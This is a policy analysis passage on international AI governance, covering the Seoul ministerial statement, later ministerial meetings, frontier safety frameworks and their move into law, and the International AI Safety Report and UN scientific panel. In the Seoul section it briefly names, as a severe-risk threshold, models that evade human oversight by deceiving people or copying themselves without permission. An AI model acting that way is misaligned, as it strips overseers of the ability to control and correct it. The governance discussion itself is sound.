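The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is not legally enforceable, but it can still create political commitments. The strength of each commitment depends largely on the verb, and the statement uses a range of verbs.

| Wording | What ministers applied it to | What a government would have to do |
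|---|---|---|
| "committed to" | Access to AI resources for small firms and researchers; AI education; progress in AI technology | Support these aims, with no amount or date |
| "resolve to" | Future scientific reports on AI risk | Work with others on the reports |
| "plan to" | Sharing best practices and test datasets; defining thresholds for severe risk | Try to do so, with a target date for the thresholds only |
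| "recognize" and "acknowledge" | Governments' role in managing risks from frontier models and promoting outside evaluation | Nothing specific |
| "encourage" | Developers' efforts to assess and reduce harm; low-power chips | Nothing, because the request is to others |

The ministers use the phrase "committed to" four times, twice under innovation and twice under inclusivity, but never in the section on safety. In that section, they come closest to promising regulation when they "recognize" their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, which does not require any government to pass a law.

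The most concrete safety item concerns thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Ministers said a model might cross one if it could meaningfully help people make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds together with companies, civil society and academia, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This offered civil society a role in substantive work, but ministers didn't specify who would take part or who would choose among the proposals. The closing statement in Paris set no thresholds.

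The British announcement went further than the statement ministers had signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had only planned to collaborate on identifying them. It also said that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards against models that evade oversight. In the statement, ministers "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse, including by working with developers. The signed text is the better basis for holding a government to its word, since a minister can fairly reply that ministers never agreed to the press release.

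Donelan described a division of labour in which companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release models, while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". The companies had promised to do their part a day earlier, in separate voluntary commitments.

### Later ministerial meetings

APEC held its first digital and AI ministerial in Incheon, South Korea, on 4 August 2025. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, chaired the meeting, and ministers from all 21 member economies attended, including those from the United States and China. Their statement is mostly about connectivity, skills and growth. On safety, they supported "continued work" to improve trust and fairness (APEC (2025)). South Korea and the World Bank hosted a forum for innovators and researchers a day later (APEC (2025)), too late to inform the ministers' statement.

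The second APEC meeting, in Chengdu in July 2026, produced an even more cautious text. Ministers acknowledged their economies' "different approaches" and mostly encouraged one another to share experience, often adding that this should be voluntary. The dangers they named were data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of AI (APEC (2026)). They did not mention frontier models, safety testing or loss of human control. In Seoul, ministers named severe risks but did not get China's signature. APEC is an economic body whose ministers would probably have concentrated on growth anyway, so this difference is weak evidence that Washington and Beijing can agree only on a text that leaves such risks out. Business has a standing advisory council, whose work the ministers noted. They mentioned civil society only as one of several groups with which economies might voluntarily share practices.

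Outsiders have a better formal position in the Global Partnership on AI, which has 44 member countries. Ministers sit on its council alongside senior representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and technical experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Bae and Singapore's Josephine Teo co-chaired a closed council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, which lasted two and a half hours. Business at OECD, which represents business in the OECD's work, says it has presented its views there.

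The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary with a list of projects, such as live data on computing capacity and analysis of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026)). The list is more practical than most declarations, partly because the Partnership has OECD staff to do the work after the ministers leave. But the summary attributes the priorities to "Ministers and Heads of Delegation", so readers cannot tell whether the unions or civil society groups changed any of them.

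More than 60 ministers came to the UN Dialogue in July 2026, by far the most at any of these meetings, but they had less to decide there than at any of the others. The co-chairs were ambassadors, not ministers. Governments on a speakers' list took turns delivering prepared statements for two hours on the first day and an hour and a half on the second afternoon, when Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke first (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). If only 60 ministers had spoken, each would have had about three and a half minutes.

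A speaker's rank mattered little in that format. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, and that a director-general of the European Commission spoke for the EU. Ministers who fly to Geneva to read out a short speech have usually also come to meet other ministers.

### Promoting an industry while guarding against its risks

The same minister often has to attract AI investment and protect the public from AI. Bae, who ran LG AI Research before entering government, did both in New Delhi, co-chairing a council on safe and trustworthy AI and using it to present South Korea's expansion of computing capacity. Before the meeting, Bae discussed a technology deal between South Korea and the United States with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director (DigitalToday). In September, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Bae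 presented South Korea's AI policies and a large national investment project, and asked other members to take an interest in South Korea's digital policies (The Korea Times' *Korea's science minister attends G20 Innovation Ministerial event* (2026)).

Hosts can also use a declaration to promote their own industries. South Korea is a leading chipmaker, and before the Seoul summit its science ministry expected the session to highlight the country's plans for low-power AI chips. In the declaration, ministers encouraged companies to use such chips. There is a decent environmental case for this, but South Korean manufacturers also stood to gain.

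At the 2025 Paris summit, the French government placed heads of leading AI companies alongside heads of state. Tanner and colleagues think it repeated this strategy at the G7 in 2026. Days after the Paris summit, Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the British AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on AI in public services. The institute also tests Anthropic's models. A separate Paris declaration on AI safety and security, from November 2026, has the support of both governments and developers, including Canada, the Canadian developer Cohere and the French company Mistral (Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

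Ministers do not accept that the two roles conflict. They usually argue that people will not use technology they distrust, so safety helps the industry. The signatories of the 2026 Paris declaration say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption" (Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). In New Delhi, Bae said that governments should move from discussing AI's potential to using it responsibly and achieving tangible results. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, went further in Chengdu, arguing that countries can address the risks "only if we uphold innovation-driven growth" and share its benefits (APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026)). CCPIT (2026), a Chinese trade promotion body, reports that Li also called for joint rulemaking alongside industrial development.

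The defence is stronger for poorer countries, because their ministers rarely have a big domestic AI company to protect. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A government without computers or trained staff cannot check a foreign company's safety claims. That may help explain why governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN Dialogue, while most other groups ranked safety first.

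The defence is strongest for everyday failures. A bank that deploys an unreliable chatbot loses customers, so a minister who wants the industry to grow has good reason to demand better testing. The defence is much weaker for rare and severe risks, where a precaution might delay a national company's best model and mostly benefit people abroad. Managing these risks would require putting safety ahead of promotion, but in Seoul ministers used their firmest verb for promotion. Some governments have addressed the same conflict in other industries by giving the two jobs to separate bodies. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new agency.

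## How do forums produce shared practices and action plans?

Companies and researchers develop most of the methods for managing particular risks, and summit declarations rarely describe them in detail. These methods reach governments in several steps. A company or researcher tries a practice and describes it at a forum. Others compare versions of it, a summit text recommends it, and organisations report whether they follow it. Sometimes a legislature then makes it compulsory. Safety frameworks went through all these steps in about two years, though not always in that order.

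### The first safety frameworks

The idea of frontier AI safety policies came from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the proposal to 2023 and the first company policy, Anthropic's, to September of that year, shortly before the Bletchley summit.

A framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and states in advance what it will do if a model has it. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches the threshold needs tighter security against theft and stronger safeguards against misuse. Deciding this in advance is useful because a company with a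 finished model and a launch date has an incentive to find the risk acceptable.

The Bletchley summit gave companies an occasion to describe their safety policies. Meta, for instance, prepared an overview of its policies for the summit, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites. But of the 16 companies that made pledges in Seoul six months later, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

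METR compared those three policies in August 2024 and had extended the comparison to 12 companies by December 2025. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight give conditions for halting a model's development. But the details vary. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be weapon maker with the tools available in 2021. Cohere sets no capability thresholds and focuses on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. A government that recommends "a safety framework" therefore leaves companies considerable freedom to decide what it contains.

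### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and pledges for advanced AI, ranks the commitments among the lightest and suggests that they reflect weeks of negotiation with the companies.

The Seoul commitments were more exact than the earlier pledge at Bletchley, where four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly.

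The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. The companies promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep a model within them. They would assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model.

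Companies also promised to be accountable by assigning staff and resources to this work and reporting on it publicly. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They could change their approach as the science developed, but had to publish their reasons.

Civil society has a very small role in this text. Companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", but the only ones named are the companies' home governments. Under the last of the eight commitments, each company should explain "how, if at all" it involves outsiders, including civil society, in assessing its models and its framework. A company can meet this commitment by saying that it involves nobody. Campaigners can still use the commitment to ask for an explanation, but it does not guarantee that they will be consulted.

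The pledge spread after the summit. Three days before the Paris meeting, the British government added the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai to the list, MLex (2025) reported. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had already signed domestic commitments in December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul ones. They promised to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can do. Chinese companies could therefore adopt the practice without joining an agreement that two foreign governments had organised.

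### Which companies published a framework

At the Paris deadline, ten of the original 16 companies were at least partly compliant, according to the tracker that ITU cites. The later list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also shows that ten have published a framework. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI have not. IBM has instead summarised its existing governance practices. Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count it.

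Of the four later signatories, Nvidia and Magic published frameworks and the two Chinese companies did not. This brought the total to 12 of 20 signatories, which was still METR's count in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that the problem is not specific to China, since five of the eight companies without one are from elsewhere.

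The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Three of the original 16 signatories had detailed frameworks before Seoul, and ten had at least a draft by March 2025, the month after Paris. That month, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) first counted 12 frameworks across all companies. None of the remaining signatories published one in the following nine months. No summit set a new deadline, and companies that had missed the first had little reason to hurry.

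Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the pledge to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, examines what the 12 frameworks commit companies to. It scores each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

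These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and the study accepts that a young field may naturally score poorly beside industries with decades of practice. A more useful comparison is with an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which would score 54 per cent. Companies could therefore triple the median score using only methods that at least one competitor already has. Sharing practices is meant to produce this kind of improvement, which has mostly not happened so far.

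Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often qualified serious decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened their promises in later versions without clear justification, although the Seoul text requires them to give reasons for changes. The study scores what companies wrote, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

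Following these changes takes continuous work. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them numbered 3.1 or higher and released after February 2026. Non-profits do most of this work. CSIS reports that the Midas Project, which runs the Seoul tracker, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which covers much more than frameworks, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe).

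Civil society has thus had more influence by writing and examining safety frameworks than by attending summits, but that influence belongs to a few technical organisations. METR proposed the practice, offers to help companies write their policies, and publishes a list of the companies that have done so. Attending every summit would not necessarily give a consumer group in Nairobi a comparable role.

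### How the practice became law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, including at least one that the model has not reached.

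Independent experts wrote the code at the European Commission's request, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. Participants could comment on successive drafts, though the experts decided what to keep. This gave civil society more opportunity to comment than it had on the Seoul commitments.

Access was uneven, however. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the process, while civil society had far fewer opportunities to take part. There is a reasonable case for some separate meetings, because the code needed the developers' signatures to work and they knew the most about how they test models. But this also gave them bargaining power, and other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard.

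Companies argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the Act, but Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators but, as CSIS explains, exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

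California moved more directly from practice to law when its legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that major developers have already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

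SB 53 also fixes some weaknesses of the voluntary version. A company that changes its framework substantially must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The company still decides what its framework says, because the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Stelling and colleagues think it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

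Civil society had most influence at this step. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, which in California usually means they promoted it and worked with its author on the text. Labour and AI safety groups supported it, as did one developer, Anthropic. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators then narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

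New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement but lost it in negotiations. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, does require annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks. The audits start in January 2028, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that no certified auditors or agreed methods existed yet. In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law to help create both, but warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise that a company "may" ask outside experts for advice.

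These state laws may not last. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 in the US House uses many of the same elements but would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The federal version could therefore be much stronger than California's law, or weaker than Illinois's existing law if negotiators remove the blocking power and keep the override.

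### Company reports and joint tests

The G7's Hiroshima process relies on self-reporting. Its code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and companies use an OECD questionnaire to describe how they carry them out. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, which began in February 2025. Fifteen months later the total was still 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American civil society group. Most organisations willing to report had apparently done so at the start.

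After a pilot, the OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. It is shorter and aims to attract small and medium-sized firms. The OECD describes it as the only international framework of its kind (OECD, 2026). A simpler form should bring in more reports, but a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model can say little about severe risks, so more reports would not necessarily provide better information about the most capable systems.

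Developers were involved in this framework before civil society was. OECD's *G7 reporting framework* says that "leading AI developers" informed its design. CAIDP joined the process's partner community in October 2025, when the questionnaire had already been in use for eight months. It was one of ten organisations admitted on the same day and, by its own account, among the first from civil society. CAIDP could still comment on the revision, and the published reports let any outside group compare companies' answers to the same questions, which companies' own frameworks do not allow.

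National AI safety institutes develop shared practices by testing models together. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating this work. The institutes formed a network that November. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

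In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run the same tests on the same models, often in different languages, and compare the results. An early exercise showed that small differences in set-up could change the results, so two governments might disagree about a model only because they had tested it differently. The third exercise, reported in July 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information and how well they carry out cyberattacks. Its main purpose was to improve the testing methods, and it did not rank the models.

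This work gets less attention than a declaration but may be more useful to a ministry that needs to check a company's claims. Civil society has no formal part in it because the institutes belong to governments and some tests involve details that could help an attacker. Outside researchers can still reuse the methods the institutes publish, and groups that know a language well could help write better test questions in that language.

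### Action plans from Shanghai and New Delhi

An action plan should specify who will do what, by when, with what money, and how others can check. The Seoul commitments met that standard fairly well. They listed 16 companies and a deadline, and anyone could look for the documents on the companies' websites. They needed no public money because the companies paid for their own work.

The Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan covers 13 subjects, including computing infrastructure, data, energy use, standards and safety. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, testing systems and the sharing of information about threats. It invites civil society, among many other groups, to take part. But it addresses its requests to everyone in general and contains no deadlines, budget or procedure for reviewing progress.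 It therefore works better as a statement of what China wants other countries to discuss than as an action plan.

In a speech at the same conference, Premier Li Qiang made the event's most concrete proposal, a world AI cooperation organisation with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The plan makes no one responsible for its broad aims, and a permanent body with staff could take on that role. Such a body would also give the host government considerable influence over the agenda, as summit hosts have had.

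The New Delhi summit produced more specific outputs. Governments prepared them in seven working groups before the summit, and the declaration took note of them. They include a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of safety tools, benchmarks and best practices. Brazil and Japan led the group that produced the Commons.

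A library of tools is easier to use than a principle. A regulator with three technical staff could use a test from the library next week, but it would have to work out for itself what "trustworthy AI" requires. The outputs name a product and, in some cases, the countries that led the work. But governments described them as voluntary and gave them no common budget, so someone has to keep paying for the library after the host turns to other priorities, and no one has to report whether anybody uses it.

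At the same summit, AI companies, including Indian ones, voluntarily pledged to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also pledged to improve testing across languages and cultures, which addresses the problem of untested languages.

Like the Seoul commitments, these pledges specify who will act, but they are less demanding. Neither requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. Their value depends on how much usage data a company releases and how many languages it tests, and each company decides both. No outside body is responsible for checking. A group that wanted to check would first need to know which languages a company had tested and what results it got, as a starting point comparable to the published framework that trackers of the Seoul pledge could use.

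### Do voluntary practices only record what companies already do?

Critics of voluntary practices say companies agree only to what they already do, so a summit gives them credit for ordinary business. The Seoul text partly supports this. The signatories affirm that they will "implement current best practices", such as testing models for severe threats and protecting them from theft. Three of the largest developers already had frameworks, and the wording is loose enough to let the others write weak ones.

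The pledge does seem to have changed what some companies did. Thirteen of the 16 companies had no detailed framework when they signed, and seven of them produced one within ten months. Some might have done so anyway, because the EU was already turning its AI Act into detailed rules and customers had begun to ask about safety. But the pledge probably explains why publications clustered around the Paris deadline. The summit seems to have spread an existing practice from the leading companies to those further behind, without improving it much.

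Defenders of voluntary practices also argue that these practices make it easier to pass laws later. Legislators can copy a method that companies have already tried, and a company that has publicly promised to follow a framework cannot easily claim that a legal duty to have one is impossible to meet. California's legislators used this argument in the text of SB 53. Anthropic, which already had a framework, endorsed the bill and now publishes a separate one to comply with it.

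CSIS gives the summits less credit. It thinks pledges and laws developed side by side because the same few companies, academics and civil society groups worked on both between 2023 and 2025. Bengio, for instance, supported an earlier California bill and then helped lead work on the EU code. Some civil society groups active on both sides of the Atlantic had the same philanthropic funders. People from the Global Majority were notably absent. If CSIS is right, a group gains influence mainly by following an idea from one process to the next, which takes years of paid staff time.

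Building law on voluntary practice also has a drawback, since lawmakers tend to adopt the limits of that practice. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which other states moved towards the mild final version of SB 53 after California passed it. Several stronger measures were dropped. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills has that requirement. New York removed a ban on releasing models that pose too great a risk, although the companies had accepted a similar rule in Seoul.

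Without a ban, the company that stands to profit from releasing a model also decides, under a voluntary pledge, whether the risk is too high. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments, but points out that no authority could have forced the decision and that another company might have released the model. CSIS also notes, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that attackers can often get around current safeguards, so laws would not remove the danger completely.

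## How do scientific experts shape what governments agree on?

Experts influence international AI meetings by speaking at sessions, advising the host, or writing an assessment that governments receive before they meet.

Speeches usually have the least effect on the final text, because officials have mostly settled it by then. At the Paris summit, Yoshua Bengio had what Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* calls a "testy exchange" with Fu Ying, a former Chinese official now at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The exchange made the news, but the governments signing the Paris statement did not have to respond to either of them.

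Advisers can have much more influence if the host wants their advice. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up a temporary expert group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in international discussions, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Its 2024 report proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the General Assembly created both the following year.

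A written assessment reaches many governments at once, but its authors usually agree not to make recommendations. Governments now receive two such assessments on AI, the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's scientific panel. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed on 2 November 2023 to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research, without policy recommendations, and assigned the secretariat to the UK.

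Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on the report's scope, content and wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix. Governments are therefore consulted but do not make the final decision, which is also civil society's usual position at a summit.

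Many of the nominees are not scientists. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the nominees for the first edition, more than half of whom worked for ministries, other state bodies or international organisations. Japan nominated an executive from Sony. By July 2025 the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page. Such a panel can probably tell the chair what governments will find hard to accept, but it is less suited to checking technical claims, which outside specialists do more of when they review early drafts.

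Companies and civil society groups review a later draft, and the writers use their comments "where appropriate". The first edition credits 19 civil society reviewers and 14 from industry, and the second credits more of each. A few non-profits also helped with the drafting. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, the French group that scored companies' safety frameworks, led a chapter of the second edition.

### The report's reception in Paris

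The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Ninety-six experts contributed, and they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a foreword promising "no adoption of this technology without safety". Bengio presented the findings at the ENS in Paris, as Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI* reported.

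RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that organisers of the Paris summit moved discussion of the report to a back room, while banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, called a leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Governments then published the draft unchanged. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* points out that France had supported the report at Bletchley and signed a declaration there that named these risks. Stephen Casper, quoted in thezvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, compared Paris to a climate summit that invites the fossil fuel industry and ignores the climate scientists.

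Russell and Casper had both worked on the safety report, so they were not neutral. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, from a UN-run programme, is more sympathetic to the organisers. It describes the safety report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules", and notes that Fu, once China's ambassador to Britain, complained about the safety report's length. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, said that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results brought no tangible progress.

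The declaration probably left out the report because France wanted a different kind of summit and other leaders were happy to go along with it. The report was 298 pages long and arrived only twelve days before the summit, but governments had had an interim version since May 2024, so the timing is a weak excuse. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. The report could inform ministers about a risk, but France, as host, still decided how much of the summit to spend on it.

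### What changed in the second edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It drops the 2025 edition's chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable models. Bengio writes in the foreword that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and avoids overlap with the UN panel. The new edition also has more specific forecasts and scenarios, and a section on how societies can withstand harm when safeguards fail.

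The writers' evidence also went out of date quickly. They finished the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced o3, a model that passed a test of abstract reasoning Bengio had thought out of reach, and he had to add a note at the front. The team later began publishing updates between editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities in October, and an update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards in November.

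The United States is missing from the second edition's list of nominating countries, though the other 29 remain. Bengio has said that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. Because the chair has the final say over the text, their refusal did not change it or delay publication. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, can now more easily disown the findings.

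India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the report's forewords, so the host government in New Delhi at least publicly associated itself with the report, as France had. Vaishnaw tied safety to "fair access to compute and data", development questions that the narrower edition mostly does not cover.

### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution as the UN Dialogue. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 people, taking account of governments' nominations, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no country may have more than two members. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is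 a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler.

The panel's experts had about three months to write a report for the Dialogue. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel released the report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened, which probably left ministers little time to change their prepared speeches. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

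Two of the panel's findings matter directly to anyone negotiating a declaration. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary commitments, and found that these rarely include any measurement of whether they work in practice. Governments therefore cannot yet know how well most of the measures they recommend to one another will work.

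The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the evidence, which is useful for a body with members from the United States, China and Russia. It also leaves others to draw the political conclusion. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

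But it is hard to describe evidence without giving advice. The panel calls dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical". It describes existing venues, including the four summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option". A government that prefers the summits could fairly read that as a recommendation to give the UN a larger role.

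### The challenge to the panel's independence

A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or governments. They stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that readers cannot check its independence.

Much of the case concerns money and interests. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has not published declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat belongs to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims.

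Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's method. The panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and does not explain how members settled disputes. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. It also does not explain why some subjects get more attention than others. Tucker and colleagues think the focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk takes attention away from the everyday harms of existing systems and reflects the research interests of prominent members.

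The UN's published rules, which are older than the article, address some of the article's concerns. Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. If the UN follows these rules, governments are not filtering the text, which was one of the article's main concerns. But the rules do not require the UN to publish the disclosures, so outsiders still have to rely on the UN's assurance that it has managed any conflicts.

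The complaint about priorities is weaker. Only three of the preliminary report's eight main findings are mostly about frontier models or AI agents. The others cover unequal access, countries' capacity to influence and use AI, the erosion of shared facts, and human rights. But the suspicion that a small circle sets the agenda has some basis. At least five of the 40 members, including Bengio, had already worked on the International AI Safety Report as writers, advisers or government nominees. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel. When the two reports agree, governments should not treat them as two fully independent opinions.

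Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method and records of its deliberations, and to set out competing views with a level of confidence for each. They also propose pooled funding, a clearer separation from the secretariat, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest that could require members to step aside. Their first proposal would take few resources and address the most objections. The International AI Safety Report would benefit from some of the same measures, since staff of the UK's AI Security Institute run part of its secretariat.

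The critics also disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### Should governments approve the text?

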